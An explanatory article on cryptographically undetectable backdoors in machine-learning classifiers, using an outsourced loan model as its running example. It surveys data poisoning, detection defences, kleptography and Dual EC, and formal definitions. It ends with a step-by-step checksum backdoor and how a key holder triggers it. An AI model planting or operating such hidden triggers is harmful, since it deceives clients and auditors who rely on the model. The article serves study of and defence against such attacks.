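# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning classifiers, and what they mean for lending and admissions decisions

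## The outsourced loan classifier and the basic concepts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" or "deny". Machine learning produces such programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Whoever runs that process can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change the program's answer by slightly altering the input. In 2022 four cryptographers proved that some of these backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

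Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, introduce the problem with a bank. The bank wants a classifier that takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount and returns a decision. It hires an outside provider, Snoogle, to build one. Before accepting the product, the bank runs it on applications that it kept back from the provider, and finds it accurate. Snoogle, meanwhile, opens a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee it tells an applicant which few bits of the file to change, for instance the least significant bits of the requested amount, and the bank's classifier then approves the loan. (Real application forms restrict what an applicant can alter, which narrows the attack.)

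In this example, Snoogle is the trainer and the bank is the client. Anyone who inspects the model is an auditor, and whoever has the secret that activates the backdoor is the key holder. Such outsourcing is common because training takes computing power and expertise that many organisations lack. Or Zamir, one of the four cryptographers, told the Institute for Advanced Study that using a network just as a stranger delivered it is "inherently dangerous" (*Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning*, 2022).

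### What the bank's test measures

The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sums, so layer $i$ computes $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The last layer gives a score for each category. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers on a set of labelled examples closer to the labels.

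Training normally starts from random weights, because networks tend to get stuck in poor configurations otherwise. Two honest trainers using the same data and procedure will therefore deliver different weights, so the client has no single correct network to compare with the one it received.

So the client tests the classifier's behaviour. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the usual check. The client keeps a held-out set of labelled examples that the trainer never gets, measures the network's accuracy on it, and accepts the network if the accuracy reaches a target $a^*$. This is a sound way to estimate how often the classifier errs on typical applications, but it is close to useless for finding a rare trigger.

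Suppose that one input in $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion, meets the condition that sets off the backdoor. The chance that $N$ randomly drawn test cases include at least one such input is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-40})^N \approx \frac{N}{2^{40}}.$$

With 10,000 test cases, the chance of triggering the backdoor by accident is about one in 110 million. With a million, it is one in 1.1 million, and the bank would need about 760 billion applications for an even chance. Triggering it would not help the bank much either, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 cases, and the triggered decision would look like another mistake. Snoogle's customers don't rely on chance, since they submit an input that the key holder built for them.

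Even in networks that nobody tampered with, a tiny change to some inputs can make the classifier err. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and Gu and colleagues liken them to bugs in an honestly trained model. Anyone with enough skill may be able to search for a natural adversarial example, but activating a planted backdoor requires the key. A backdoor can also work with a much smaller change. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues estimate that a natural adversarial example needs a change of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, while their backdoor needs roughly $d^{\varepsilon}$ for a small $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 coordinates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these values are 100 and about 2.5.

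### Hard problems, signatures and indistinguishability

Random tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that is rarely triggered, but an auditor who reads the code could still find a line that approves every loan whose amount ends in a particular string of digits. To hide a backdoor from a clever auditor, the trainer needs a mechanism that people cannot use even after studying it. Cryptographers have spent decades building such mechanisms, using a few basic concepts with exact meanings.

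Cryptographers measure effort against a parameter $n$, which one can think of as the length of a key. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and cryptographers call such an algorithm "efficient". Doubling $n$ from 40 to 80 multiplies $n^3$ by eight but $2^n$ by about a trillion. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, it falls below $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. If each trial has a negligible chance of success, an attacker who makes polynomially many trials still has only a negligible chance overall. The bank's spot-check is an example of this with $n = 40$.

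A one-way function is quick to compute but hard to invert. Given an output, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes, because ordinary computers seem unable to recover the primes from the product. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* notes that all cryptographic protocols rely on this assumption.

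From any one-way function it is possible to build a digital signature, a scheme for proving who wrote a message. It has three parts:

- Key generation produces a pair of keys, a private signing key and a public verification key.
- Signing takes the private key and a message and produces a short string, the signature.
- Verifying takes the public key, a message and a purported signature, and accepts or rejects.

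A signature scheme is secure if even an attacker who has the verification key, and has obtained signatures on many messages of their choosing, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues published the first scheme with a rigorous proof of this kind in 1988. A dishonest trainer can use such a scheme by putting the checking procedure inside a model, where people who read it still cannot make an input that passes the check.

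The last notion says when two things look the same. Take two ways of generating an object at random, $P_n$ and $Q_n$, and hand the result to an algorithm $A$ that outputs 1 or 0. The two are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time $A$, the difference

$$\left| \Pr_{Z \sim P_n}[A(Z) = 1] - \Pr_{Z \sim Q_n}[A(Z) = 1] \right|$$

is negligible. A loaded die fails the test, because anyone can roll it a few hundred times and count. But there are pairs of distributions that differ in a definite way and that, as far as anyone knows, no feasible computation separates. If honest training is $P_n$ and backdoored training is $Q_n$, then $A$ is the auditor, and indistinguishability means that the auditor does essentially no better than a coin toss.

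### Five years of attack and defence

Research on backdoors in neural networks began without any of this apparatus. Gu and colleagues used data poisoning. They stamped a small mark on some training images, gave those images a false label, and trained the network on the mixture, so it learned both the ordinary task and the link between the mark and the false label. On handwritten digits, the mark was a single bright pixel in a corner. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so the held-out test did not reveal the backdoor, yet the network classified nearly every marked digit as the digit the attacker wanted. For a detector of US traffic signs, the mark was the size of a Post-it note, and the detector classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the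 network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Within about a year, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a defence in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They first confirmed that an attack needs few poisoned images. With 250 of them, against 5,000 clean images in the target class, a network misclassified about 90% of marked test images. They then examined the numbers in one of the network's later layers. Training amplifies a mark that reliably predicts a label, so the poisoned images separate from the clean ones in that layer even when the raw pixels show no such gap.

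Their detector uses this drift. For each label, it collects the layer's output on every training image, subtracts the average, and finds the direction along which the results vary most. Each image's score is the square of its component along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains from scratch. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and the clean and poisoned groups each have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the two groups are guaranteed to separate when the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. With 5% of the examples poisoned, that is a distance of about eleven standard deviations. In the experiments, the detector removed many of the poisoned images and often all of them.

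That guarantee holds only if poisoned examples separate clearly enough from clean ones, however, and *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that barely do. In one set of trials, 100 of 800 images were poisoned, and the defender knew which category to examine and could discard 135 images. The spectral method caught none of the poisoned images for most pairs of categories, and about half of them at best. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of a finished network by hand instead of poisoning its training data. Their attack evaded many defences designed against poisoning and still worked at least 96% of the time. They doubted that a complete defence could exist, since an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. More recently, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reworks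 the 2018 detector for models that process program code, where attacks succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

The bank faces a further difficulty because the spectral detector is designed for a defender who has the poisoned data and trains the network. Here, Snoogle does the training, and it never has to show the bank the examples it added.

### Precedents in cryptography

The problem of the dishonest supplier is older in cryptography, where Adam Young and Moti Yung began studying it in 1996 under the name kleptography. Their paper *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (1997) considers a sealed device that produces digital signatures to a public specification. It shows how the maker can alter the device so that any two consecutive signatures reveal the owner's private key, but only to the maker. Their definition requires the altered device's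 output to be "polynomially indistinguishable" from the honest device's output for everyone except the attacker. The device contains the attacker's public encryption key but not the matching private key, so an owner who takes it apart can discover the mechanism but still can't use it to work out past or future keys. *Cliptography*, by Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015), describes a whole class of such attacks in which the output can likewise be indistinguishable from that of a truly secure "reference implementation".

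The best-known real case is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a pseudorandom number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in June 2006. Such a generator stretches a little true randomness into a long stream of unpredictable numbers, which other software uses to make its keys. Dual EC uses two public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and so multiplied by whole numbers. If the generator's secret state is $s$, it outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of $sQ$, and its next state is the horizontal coordinate of $sP$. Nobody knows how to work back from $sQ$ to $s$ efficiently on an ordinary computer.

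Suppose someone knows a number $d$ with $P = dQ$. They can reconstruct the point $sQ$ from one output by trying at most 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits the generator drops. Multiplying by $d$ gives $d \cdot sQ = sP$, which contains the next state, and from that they can compute every later output.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces what happened. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible backdoor in August 2007. NIST kept the standard, replying that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing classified memos, that the US National Security Agency had engineered the weakness. That December Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's software libraries. NIST (2014) then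 removed the generator from its draft guidance and told users to switch to another one as quickly as possible, and the final revision also left it out.

NIST's 2007 reply was a poor reason to keep the standard, but it was accurate about what inspection can show. A $Q$ computed from a secret multiplier follows the same distribution as a $Q$ drawn honestly at random, so nobody can tell from the published numbers whether someone knows such a multiplier. A backdoor also does not necessarily stay with the party that built it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed an intrusion at Juniper Networks, whose routers used Dual EC with the company's own $Q$. Intruders replaced that point with one of theirs, and little more than this change of constants let them decrypt customers' private traffic.

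### A proof in place of a contest

Until 2022, calling a backdoor in a neural network "undetectable" meant that existing detectors had missed it. Goldwasser and colleagues called the result a series of "cat-and-mouse games". They instead defined undetectability as a form of computational indistinguishability and argued by reduction, the standard method of proof in cryptography. If an efficient auditor could tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, that auditor could be used to build an efficient algorithm for a problem that cryptographers believe has none. A new detector would therefore have to break the underlying cryptography, however well it analyzed neural networks.

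*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives two kinds of construction. One uses digital signatures and applies to any classifier, and auditors who can only submit inputs and see outputs cannot detect it. The other tampers with the random initialisation of certain simple networks, and auditors cannot detect it even if they read every weight. Aleksander Mądry, a co-author of the spectral detector, told Quanta Magazine that he was not surprised and called the proof an elegant justification of intuitions the field already had. He also pointed to its main limit, which is that such a result is far harder to prove for networks with many layers, where training adjusts all the weights and might erase a pattern hidden in the starting values.

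A proof by reduction is also only as good as its assumption. The main version of the second kind of construction assumes that lattice problems, which ask for short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released papers on such problems, with results found by its unreleased Claude models. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind two encryption and signature standards faster than earlier methods, but only at key sizes far larger than those in use. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), building the machine it needs would take more atoms than the observable universe contains. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another of the four cryptographers behind the 2022 proof, told NPR that such attempts should be encouraged because they are the only thing that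 would make people trust cryptography more.

The algorithm's importance for backdoors depends on which lattices it affects. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company reports lower long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes keys shorter, and higher confidence in unstructured ones. The 2022 construction assumes hardness for arbitrary lattices, so the news, if anything, favours it. The signature-based backdoor is even less exposed because it needs only some one-way function. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, in July 2026 the company disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that left other NIST standards unaffected. A trainer who had built a backdoor on HAWK would have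 had reason to worry, but could have used a different scheme in the next model.

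## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A proof that finding a backdoor would require breaking cryptography needs exact definitions of "backdoor" and "undetectable". Goldwasser and colleagues base their definitions on three procedures, called Train, Backdoor and Activate.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Train is the honest procedure that the client ordered. It draws labelled examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which for the bank means past applicants and whether they repaid, and returns a classifier:

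$$h_n \leftarrow \mathrm{Train}^{\mathcal{D}}(1^n), \qquad h_n : \mathcal{X} \to \{-1, 1\}.$$

The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the possible inputs, each a list of $d$ numbers, and the outputs $-1$ and $1$ stand for "deny" and "approve". The parameter $n$ is again the rough length of a key, and $1^n$ is conventional notation meaning that the procedure may take time polynomial in $n$. The arrow means that the result is random, so two runs of Train can give different classifiers.

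A backdoor is a pair of procedures. Backdoor takes the place of Train and returns a key along with the classifier:

$$(\tilde{h}_n, \mathsf{bk}) \leftarrow \mathrm{Backdoor}^{\mathcal{D}}(1^n).$$

Snoogle delivers $\tilde{h}_n$ to the bank and keeps $\mathsf{bk}$. Activate takes an application $x$ and the key and returns an altered application $x' = \mathrm{Activate}(x; \mathsf{bk})$, which has to satisfy

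$$\|x - x'\|_b \le \gamma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{h}_n(x') = -\tilde{h}_n(x).$$

The inequality limits the size of the change to $\gamma$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_b$ can be any fixed measure of distance, such as the number of altered fields or the Euclidean length. The equation is the flip condition, which requires a refusal to become an approval, or the reverse, for every $x$ in $S$, the set of inputs on which the backdoor works.

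Lenders often use a score instead of a yes or no, so a second version of the definition covers models with outputs anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. The key holder chooses a target $\hat{y}$, either $-1$ or $1$, and Activate must bring the score within $\beta$ of it.

According to the paper, the key may include a complete copy of the model, which the key holder can use to work out each change. The input must also be longer than $n$ bits, which could be a constraint when the loan application form is short.

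The definition does not require a backdoor to be hidden, so secrecy has to come from a further condition. The easily spotted line of code that approves loans with certain final digits meets the definition if $S$ is the set of refused applicants. An honestly trained classifier also meets it if its natural adversarial examples are easy to find. In that case, Activate is the search for those examples, and the key is just a copy of the model.

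### What the auditor may examine

A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, no efficient auditor without the key can tell the classifier $h_n$ that Train produces from the classifier $\tilde{h}_n$ that Backdoor produces. This condition is called computational indistinguishability. Goldwasser and colleagues define three levels of undetectability, based on the auditor's access to the model.

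At the lowest level, statistic-access undetectability, the auditor sees only averages. Let $q$ be a function of the model's output and the true label, for instance 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, so that its average is the error rate. For a chosen collection of such functions and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the definition requires

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[q(h_n(X), Y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[q(\tilde{h}_n(X), Y)] \right| \le \varepsilon$$

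for every $q$ in the collection. A bank that reads an accuracy report and never touches the model is in this position. Because $q$ depends on nothing except the output and the label, such a bank could not even compare approval rates between districts.

A black-box auditor can run the model. They may submit any inputs, including ones that no real applicant would send, and choose each in the light of the earlier answers. Writing $A^{h}$ for an auditor $A$ who can query the model $h$, the requirement for every polynomial-time $A$ is

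$$\left| \Pr[A^{h_n}(1^n) = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{h}_n}(1^n) = 1] \right| \le n^{-\omega(1)},$$

where $n^{-\omega(1)}$ is shorthand for a negligible quantity.

A white-box auditor has the complete description of the model, including every weight and connection. White-box undetectability is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, because anyone with the weights can also run the model and make every black-box check. The signature-based backdoor is only black-box undetectable, because someone who inspects the model's description may find the signature-checking procedure. The other 2022 constructions are white-box undetectable, even when the trainer also hands over the training data and the random numbers used in training.

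All three levels assume that the auditor has limited computing time. Even unlimited computation would hardly help an auditor detect a statistically undetectable backdoor, because the two distributions are nearly identical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors of this kind and notes that the 2022 constructions are only computationally undetectable.

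The definition covers one model at a time, but having fifty models to examine gives a bank little extra help in detecting backdoors. If no efficient auditor has an advantage above $\delta$ on a single model, then none has an advantage above about $50\delta$ on fifty models that the trainer made independently, each with a fresh key. This is because swapping the honest models for backdoored ones one at a time changes the auditor's behaviour by at most $\delta$ per swap. If the trainer reuses a key, this general bound no longer applies, and undetectability depends on the particular construction.

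### Whether observers can copy the backdoor

Besides the auditor, Snoogle has to worry about its customers, who see their applications before and after the change. A few of them could pool these examples and start a rival service. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing such examples doesn't help anyone make new activated inputs.

The obvious definition would be that nobody without the key can produce a new adversarial example. Most classifiers would fail it for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, since they have natural adversarial examples that a competent attacker can find. So the definition compares two worlds. In the "real" world an attacker has the model and may also send Snoogle any polynomial number of applications and receive the activated versions. In the "ideal" world the attacker has the model alone. In both, the attacker wins by producing a pair $(x^*, \tilde{x}^*)$ with

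$$\|x^* - \tilde{x}^*\|_b \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{h}(x^*) \ne \tilde{h}(\tilde{x}^*).$$

The backdoor is non-replicable if for every efficient attacker $\mathcal{A}_{\text{real}}$ there is an efficient attacker $\mathcal{A}_{\text{ideal}}$ such that

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}_{\text{real}} \text{ wins}] - \Pr[\mathcal{A}_{\text{ideal}} \text{ wins}] \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Suppose a skilled outsider can find a natural adversarial example in 30% of attempts. Non-replicability means that an outsider who has also studied a thousand of Snoogle's finished applications can do at most negligibly better than some outsider who has seen none.

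The definition also requires that $\tilde{x}^*$ not be one of the applications that Snoogle returned. Without this rule, an attacker could take an activated application $\tilde{x}_1$ that Snoogle supplied, pick another ordinary application close to it, and present the two as a new pair. The model would very likely treat them differently, even though the attacker had learned nothing.

Non-replicability is independent of undetectability. The signature-based backdoor is non-replicable, but the white-box undetectable backdoor for random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a simple network, is not. Its Activate algorithm adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.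 A replicable backdoor is a commercial problem for a dishonest trainer, and for the bank it means that one leaked pair of original and altered applications could let anyone use the backdoor.

### Accuracy comes for free

Nothing in the definitions mentions accuracy, yet an undetectable backdoor has to leave it intact. Suppose that honest models err on 5% of applications and backdoored ones on 6%. An auditor could run the model on $m$ fresh labelled cases and call it backdoored if the error rate exceeds 5.5%. By a standard bound on random sampling (Hoeffding's inequality), the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

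$$e^{-2m(0.005)^2},$$

which is below 1% for 100,000 cases. In general a gap of $\delta$ takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ cases to expose. If $\delta$ were at least $1/p(n)$ for some polynomial $p$, that number would be polynomial too, and the auditor would be efficient. Undetectability rules out such an auditor, so the gap must be smaller than every $1/p(n)$.

The same reasoning applies to anything else an auditor can estimate by sampling, such as the approval rate in each district or the default rate among approved applicants. The backdoored model matches an honestly trained one on all such measures, so if honest training would have produced a discriminatory model, the backdoored model is discriminatory to the same degree. Activated inputs must also be vanishingly rare among real applications, or the sampling would reveal them.

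### Undetectable compared with what?

Each of these statements is relative to Train. A trainer could define Train as "run Backdoor and throw away the key". Train and Backdoor would then produce identical distributions of classifiers, so the backdoor would be undetectable by definition. The result is only interesting if Train is a procedure an honest provider would use.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their work on this point from that of Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who showed how to build a model that fits its training data perfectly and mislabels everything else, yet appears to any efficient observer to generalise well. That model is an obfuscated program, meaning one deliberately scrambled to be unreadable. Ordinary training doesn't produce scrambled programs, so a bank that ordered an ordinary network would have grounds for suspicion as soon as it inspected the model.

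A white-box undetectable backdoor also requires Train to be randomized. If Train were deterministic, an auditor with the training data could rerun it and compare the weights, and any difference would expose the trainer. Random Fourier features are convenient here because the honest procedure draws its first layer from a known Gaussian distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls such a distribution a "natural null hypothesis" and observes that large pre-trained networks have none, since nobody can write down the distribution of their weights. What should replace it is disputed. The bank is in an even weaker position if it hired Snoogle for expertise as well as computing power, because Snoogle then chooses Train, and the bank may be unable to judge whether that choice was natural.

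### Why a finished model is hard to certify as robust

The bank might instead ask for a guarantee that no small change to an application can flip the decision, which would make backdoors harmless even if the bank couldn't find them. A model with this property is called adversarially robust.

Suppose that someone invents an ideal training method, Train\*, whose models have no adversarial examples within distance $\gamma$ of any realistic input. Suppose also that a certifier $C$, an efficient test of finished models, passes its output at least 99% of the time. Now let a dishonest trainer have an undetectable backdoor for Train\* that works on every input. If the certifier passed the backdoored models noticeably less often, it would be a way of detecting the backdoor, so

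$$\Pr[C(\tilde{h}) = \text{“robust”}] \ge 0.99 - n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Every input to $\tilde{h}$ has an adversarial example within distance $\gamma$, which the key holder can produce. The certifier is therefore wrong about 99% of the backdoored models. A stricter certifier could avoid this by failing nearly every model, but then it would also fail the robust ones.

The scope of this argument depends on what the certifier can see. If it can only query the model, the argument covers every training method, including future ones, because the signature construction provides a black-box undetectable backdoor for all of them. If it can read the weights, the argument needs a white-box undetectable backdoor for the particular training method. Goldwasser and colleagues have one for random Fourier features, and it works even when the trainer uses a robust procedure for the last layer. But *Statistically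 Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that both of their white-box constructions only work for networks with one hidden layer.

A certifier that reads a model's weights can also rule out undetectable backdoors. Suppose a training method's models usually come with a proof of robustness that anyone can check against the weights. A backdoored model can't have a valid proof, because it isn't robust. Checking the proof would then distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, so the method could have no white-box undetectable backdoor with that $\gamma$. Goldwasser and colleagues write that their reasoning holds for any conceivable robust learning algorithm. They are right that an undetectable backdoor would rule out such a proof system for any method, but someone still has to establish one or the other for each new method.

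The argument also applies only to tests of a finished model as delivered. A client can still check how the trainer produced the model, supply the random numbers for training, or modify how the model runs so that small changes to the input no longer affect its decisions. The argument also doesn't cover an auditor with far more than polynomial time.

### Which algorithmic advances would matter

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable assumes that some computational problem is hard, so the proof becomes worthless if somebody finds a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem. AI systems have recently been finding faster algorithms for famous problems at a remarkable rate, but not every speed-up has this effect.

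The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis does not affect these backdoors, because none of them relies on 3SUM. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of $N$ numbers contains three that add up to zero. Straightforward methods take about $N^2$ steps, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992 with a proof that originated in an internal Anthropic model. For a billion numbers, leaving aside constant factors, that saves less than 2% of the work. The $N^2$ methods already ran in polynomial time, so 3SUM was easy by cryptographic standards even before this result.

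A second refutation that month comes closer to threatening the undetectability theorems, but they survive it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions on at most three variables each, grows exponentially with the number of variables. An internal OpenAI model disproved this on October 16, 2026. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* stresses that the new algorithm is subexponential and not polynomial, so it leaves open whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. Inverting a one-way function can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem, but that problem has roughly one variable for every elementary step in computing the function, usually far more than there are bits in the key.

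An attack can get faster without reaching polynomial time, though, and this matters in practice because a trainer has to pick a specific $n$. A faster attack forces them to pick a larger one. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a July 2026 attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, cut the estimated work to recover a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations for HAWK-256, the smallest version. Ordinary computers can do that much work, so an auditor who found a HAWK-256 verification key inside a model could now compute the signing key and operate the backdoor. The attack also weakened the two larger versions, but breaking them remains impractical. A larger $n$ makes signatures longer, so they need more room in the input, and a short loan form may not have enough.

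### Lattices, cliques and obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that the backdoor for random Fourier features is undetectable assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether the shortest non-zero vector in an $n$-dimensional lattice is shorter than a given length $\ell$ or at least $\alpha\ell$ long, where $\alpha$ is some polynomial in $n$. SIVP is the problem of finding $n$ independent lattice vectors, each within a factor $\alpha$ of the shortest possible. The assumption covers quantum algorithms because the known reduction runs on a quantum computer, so even a detection method that runs on an ordinary computer would yield a quantum algorithm for the lattice problems. The theorem is stronger because it only assumes the problems are hard in the worst case. A method for detecting these randomly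 generated backdoors would solve the problems for every lattice, including the hardest.

Researchers have challenged this assumption twice in recent years. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for both problems on all lattices, with $\alpha$ around $n^{4.5}$, but withdrew the claim within days after others found a flaw. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm helped inspire Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring, proposed an algorithm that would have solved plain learning with errors, the standard problem behind cryptography on unstructured lattices. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved within about nine days that the algorithm discards too much information, so it either gives wrong answers or needs at least on the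 order of $2^{n/9}$ steps. Simon posted a revised paper in October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry's result still stands.

Anthropic's November 2026 attack on structured lattices does not affect this assumption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ for structured lattices of fixed rank. This is quasi-polynomial, or slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) attributes the speed-up to the degree of the algebraic structure, which is 256, 512 or 1,024 in the standards and would have to be extremely large for the attack to give an advantage. CIRG shares Anthropic's increased confidence in unstructured lattices. Even if a quasi-polynomial attack on unstructured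 lattices were found, the backdoor theorem would still formally hold, although the trainer would need a much larger $n$.

The second white-box construction in the 2022 paper, for networks of units that output zero for negative sums (ReLU networks), relies on the hardness of Sparse PCA detection, the problem of telling plain Gaussian samples from samples with slightly more variance along one hidden direction that has few non-zero coordinates. For suitable parameters, this hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among $N$ people know each other, and then $k$ of them are picked and all made mutual acquaintances. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the added group when $k$ is well below $\sqrt{N}$. Chance alone produces groups of mutual acquaintances of only about $2\log_2 N$ people, so an exhaustive search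 for slightly larger groups succeeds in quasi-polynomial time. The conjecture can therefore support at most quasi-polynomial security, and it concerns typical cases with no worst-case guarantee behind it, which makes it a weaker basis than the hardness of lattice problems.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues thought this guarantee too weak for white-box undetectability, because a clean model and its backdoored version give different outputs on inputs that activate the backdoor. Other researchers have since found a way to overcome this problem.

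| Assumption | What it supports | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Black-box undetectable, non-replicable backdoors for any training procedure | Unproved, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves it standing. Single schemes can weaken, as HAWK did. |
| GapSVP or SIVP is hard for quantum computers on arbitrary lattices | White-box undetectable backdoors in random Fourier feature models | Unproved. The claims by Chen and Simon failed, and Anthropic's quasi-polynomial attack applies only to structured lattices. CIRG reports stronger foundations for unstructured ones. |
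| Planted clique, and through it Sparse PCA detection | White-box undetectable backdoors in ReLU networks with one hidden layer | An unproved conjecture about random instances, with a quasi-polynomial attack known from the start. |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | White-box undetectable backdoors in a broad class of neural networks and in language models | Possible in theory under further assumptions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still describes it as impractical. |

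## Backdoors built from digital signatures

To plant a black-box undetectable backdoor, a trainer can leave the honest classifier unchanged and run a second mechanism beside it. This mechanism checks each input for a secret pattern and overrides the classifier's answer when the pattern is present. Goldwasser and colleagues first build a warm-up version that uses a checksum and no cryptography, then a full version that replaces the checksum with a digital signature.

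### The checksum version

Let $N$ be the honest network, with inputs of $d$ coordinates. The trainer picks a number $n$ much smaller than $d$, divides the coordinates into $n$ groups $I_1, \dots, I_n$ of nearly equal size, and draws a secret string $v$ of $n$ random bits. Each coordinate supplies one bit through its sign, 1 if the number is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The checksum is

$$c(x) = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \bigoplus_{j \in I_i} \mathrm{sgn}(x_j) = v_i \Big).$$

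The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for parity, which is 1 if the group has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\bigwedge$ means that all $n$ comparisons must succeed. The trainer also chooses one coordinate, $x_{\text{out}}$. The delivered network $N'$ returns $N(x)$ when $c(x) = 0$ and the sign of $x_{\text{out}}$ when $c(x) = 1$.

An input $x$ chosen without knowledge of $v$ matches by accident with probability $2^{-n}$, because each of the $n$ secret bits $v_i$ is an independent coin toss that agrees with the corresponding parity of $x$ half the time. With $n = 40$, this gives the one-in-a-trillion trigger probability in the bank's spot-check. Goldwasser and colleagues have something like $n = 2048$ in mind.

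The key holder needs at most $n + 1$ sign changes. They first give $x_{\text{out}}$ the sign they want, which takes at most one change. Then, in each group with the wrong parity, they flip the sign of one coordinate other than $x_{\text{out}}$. Each flip corrects its group's parity without affecting the other groups, so this step takes at most $n$ changes. No coordinate grows in magnitude, and the key holder can pick coordinates near zero, where a change of sign is hard to notice.

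Here is a case with 12 sign bits and $n = 3$. The last bit is $x_{\text{out}}$, and its value of 0 means "deny".

| Group | Signs before | Parity | Secret bit | Signs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 1 1 1 |

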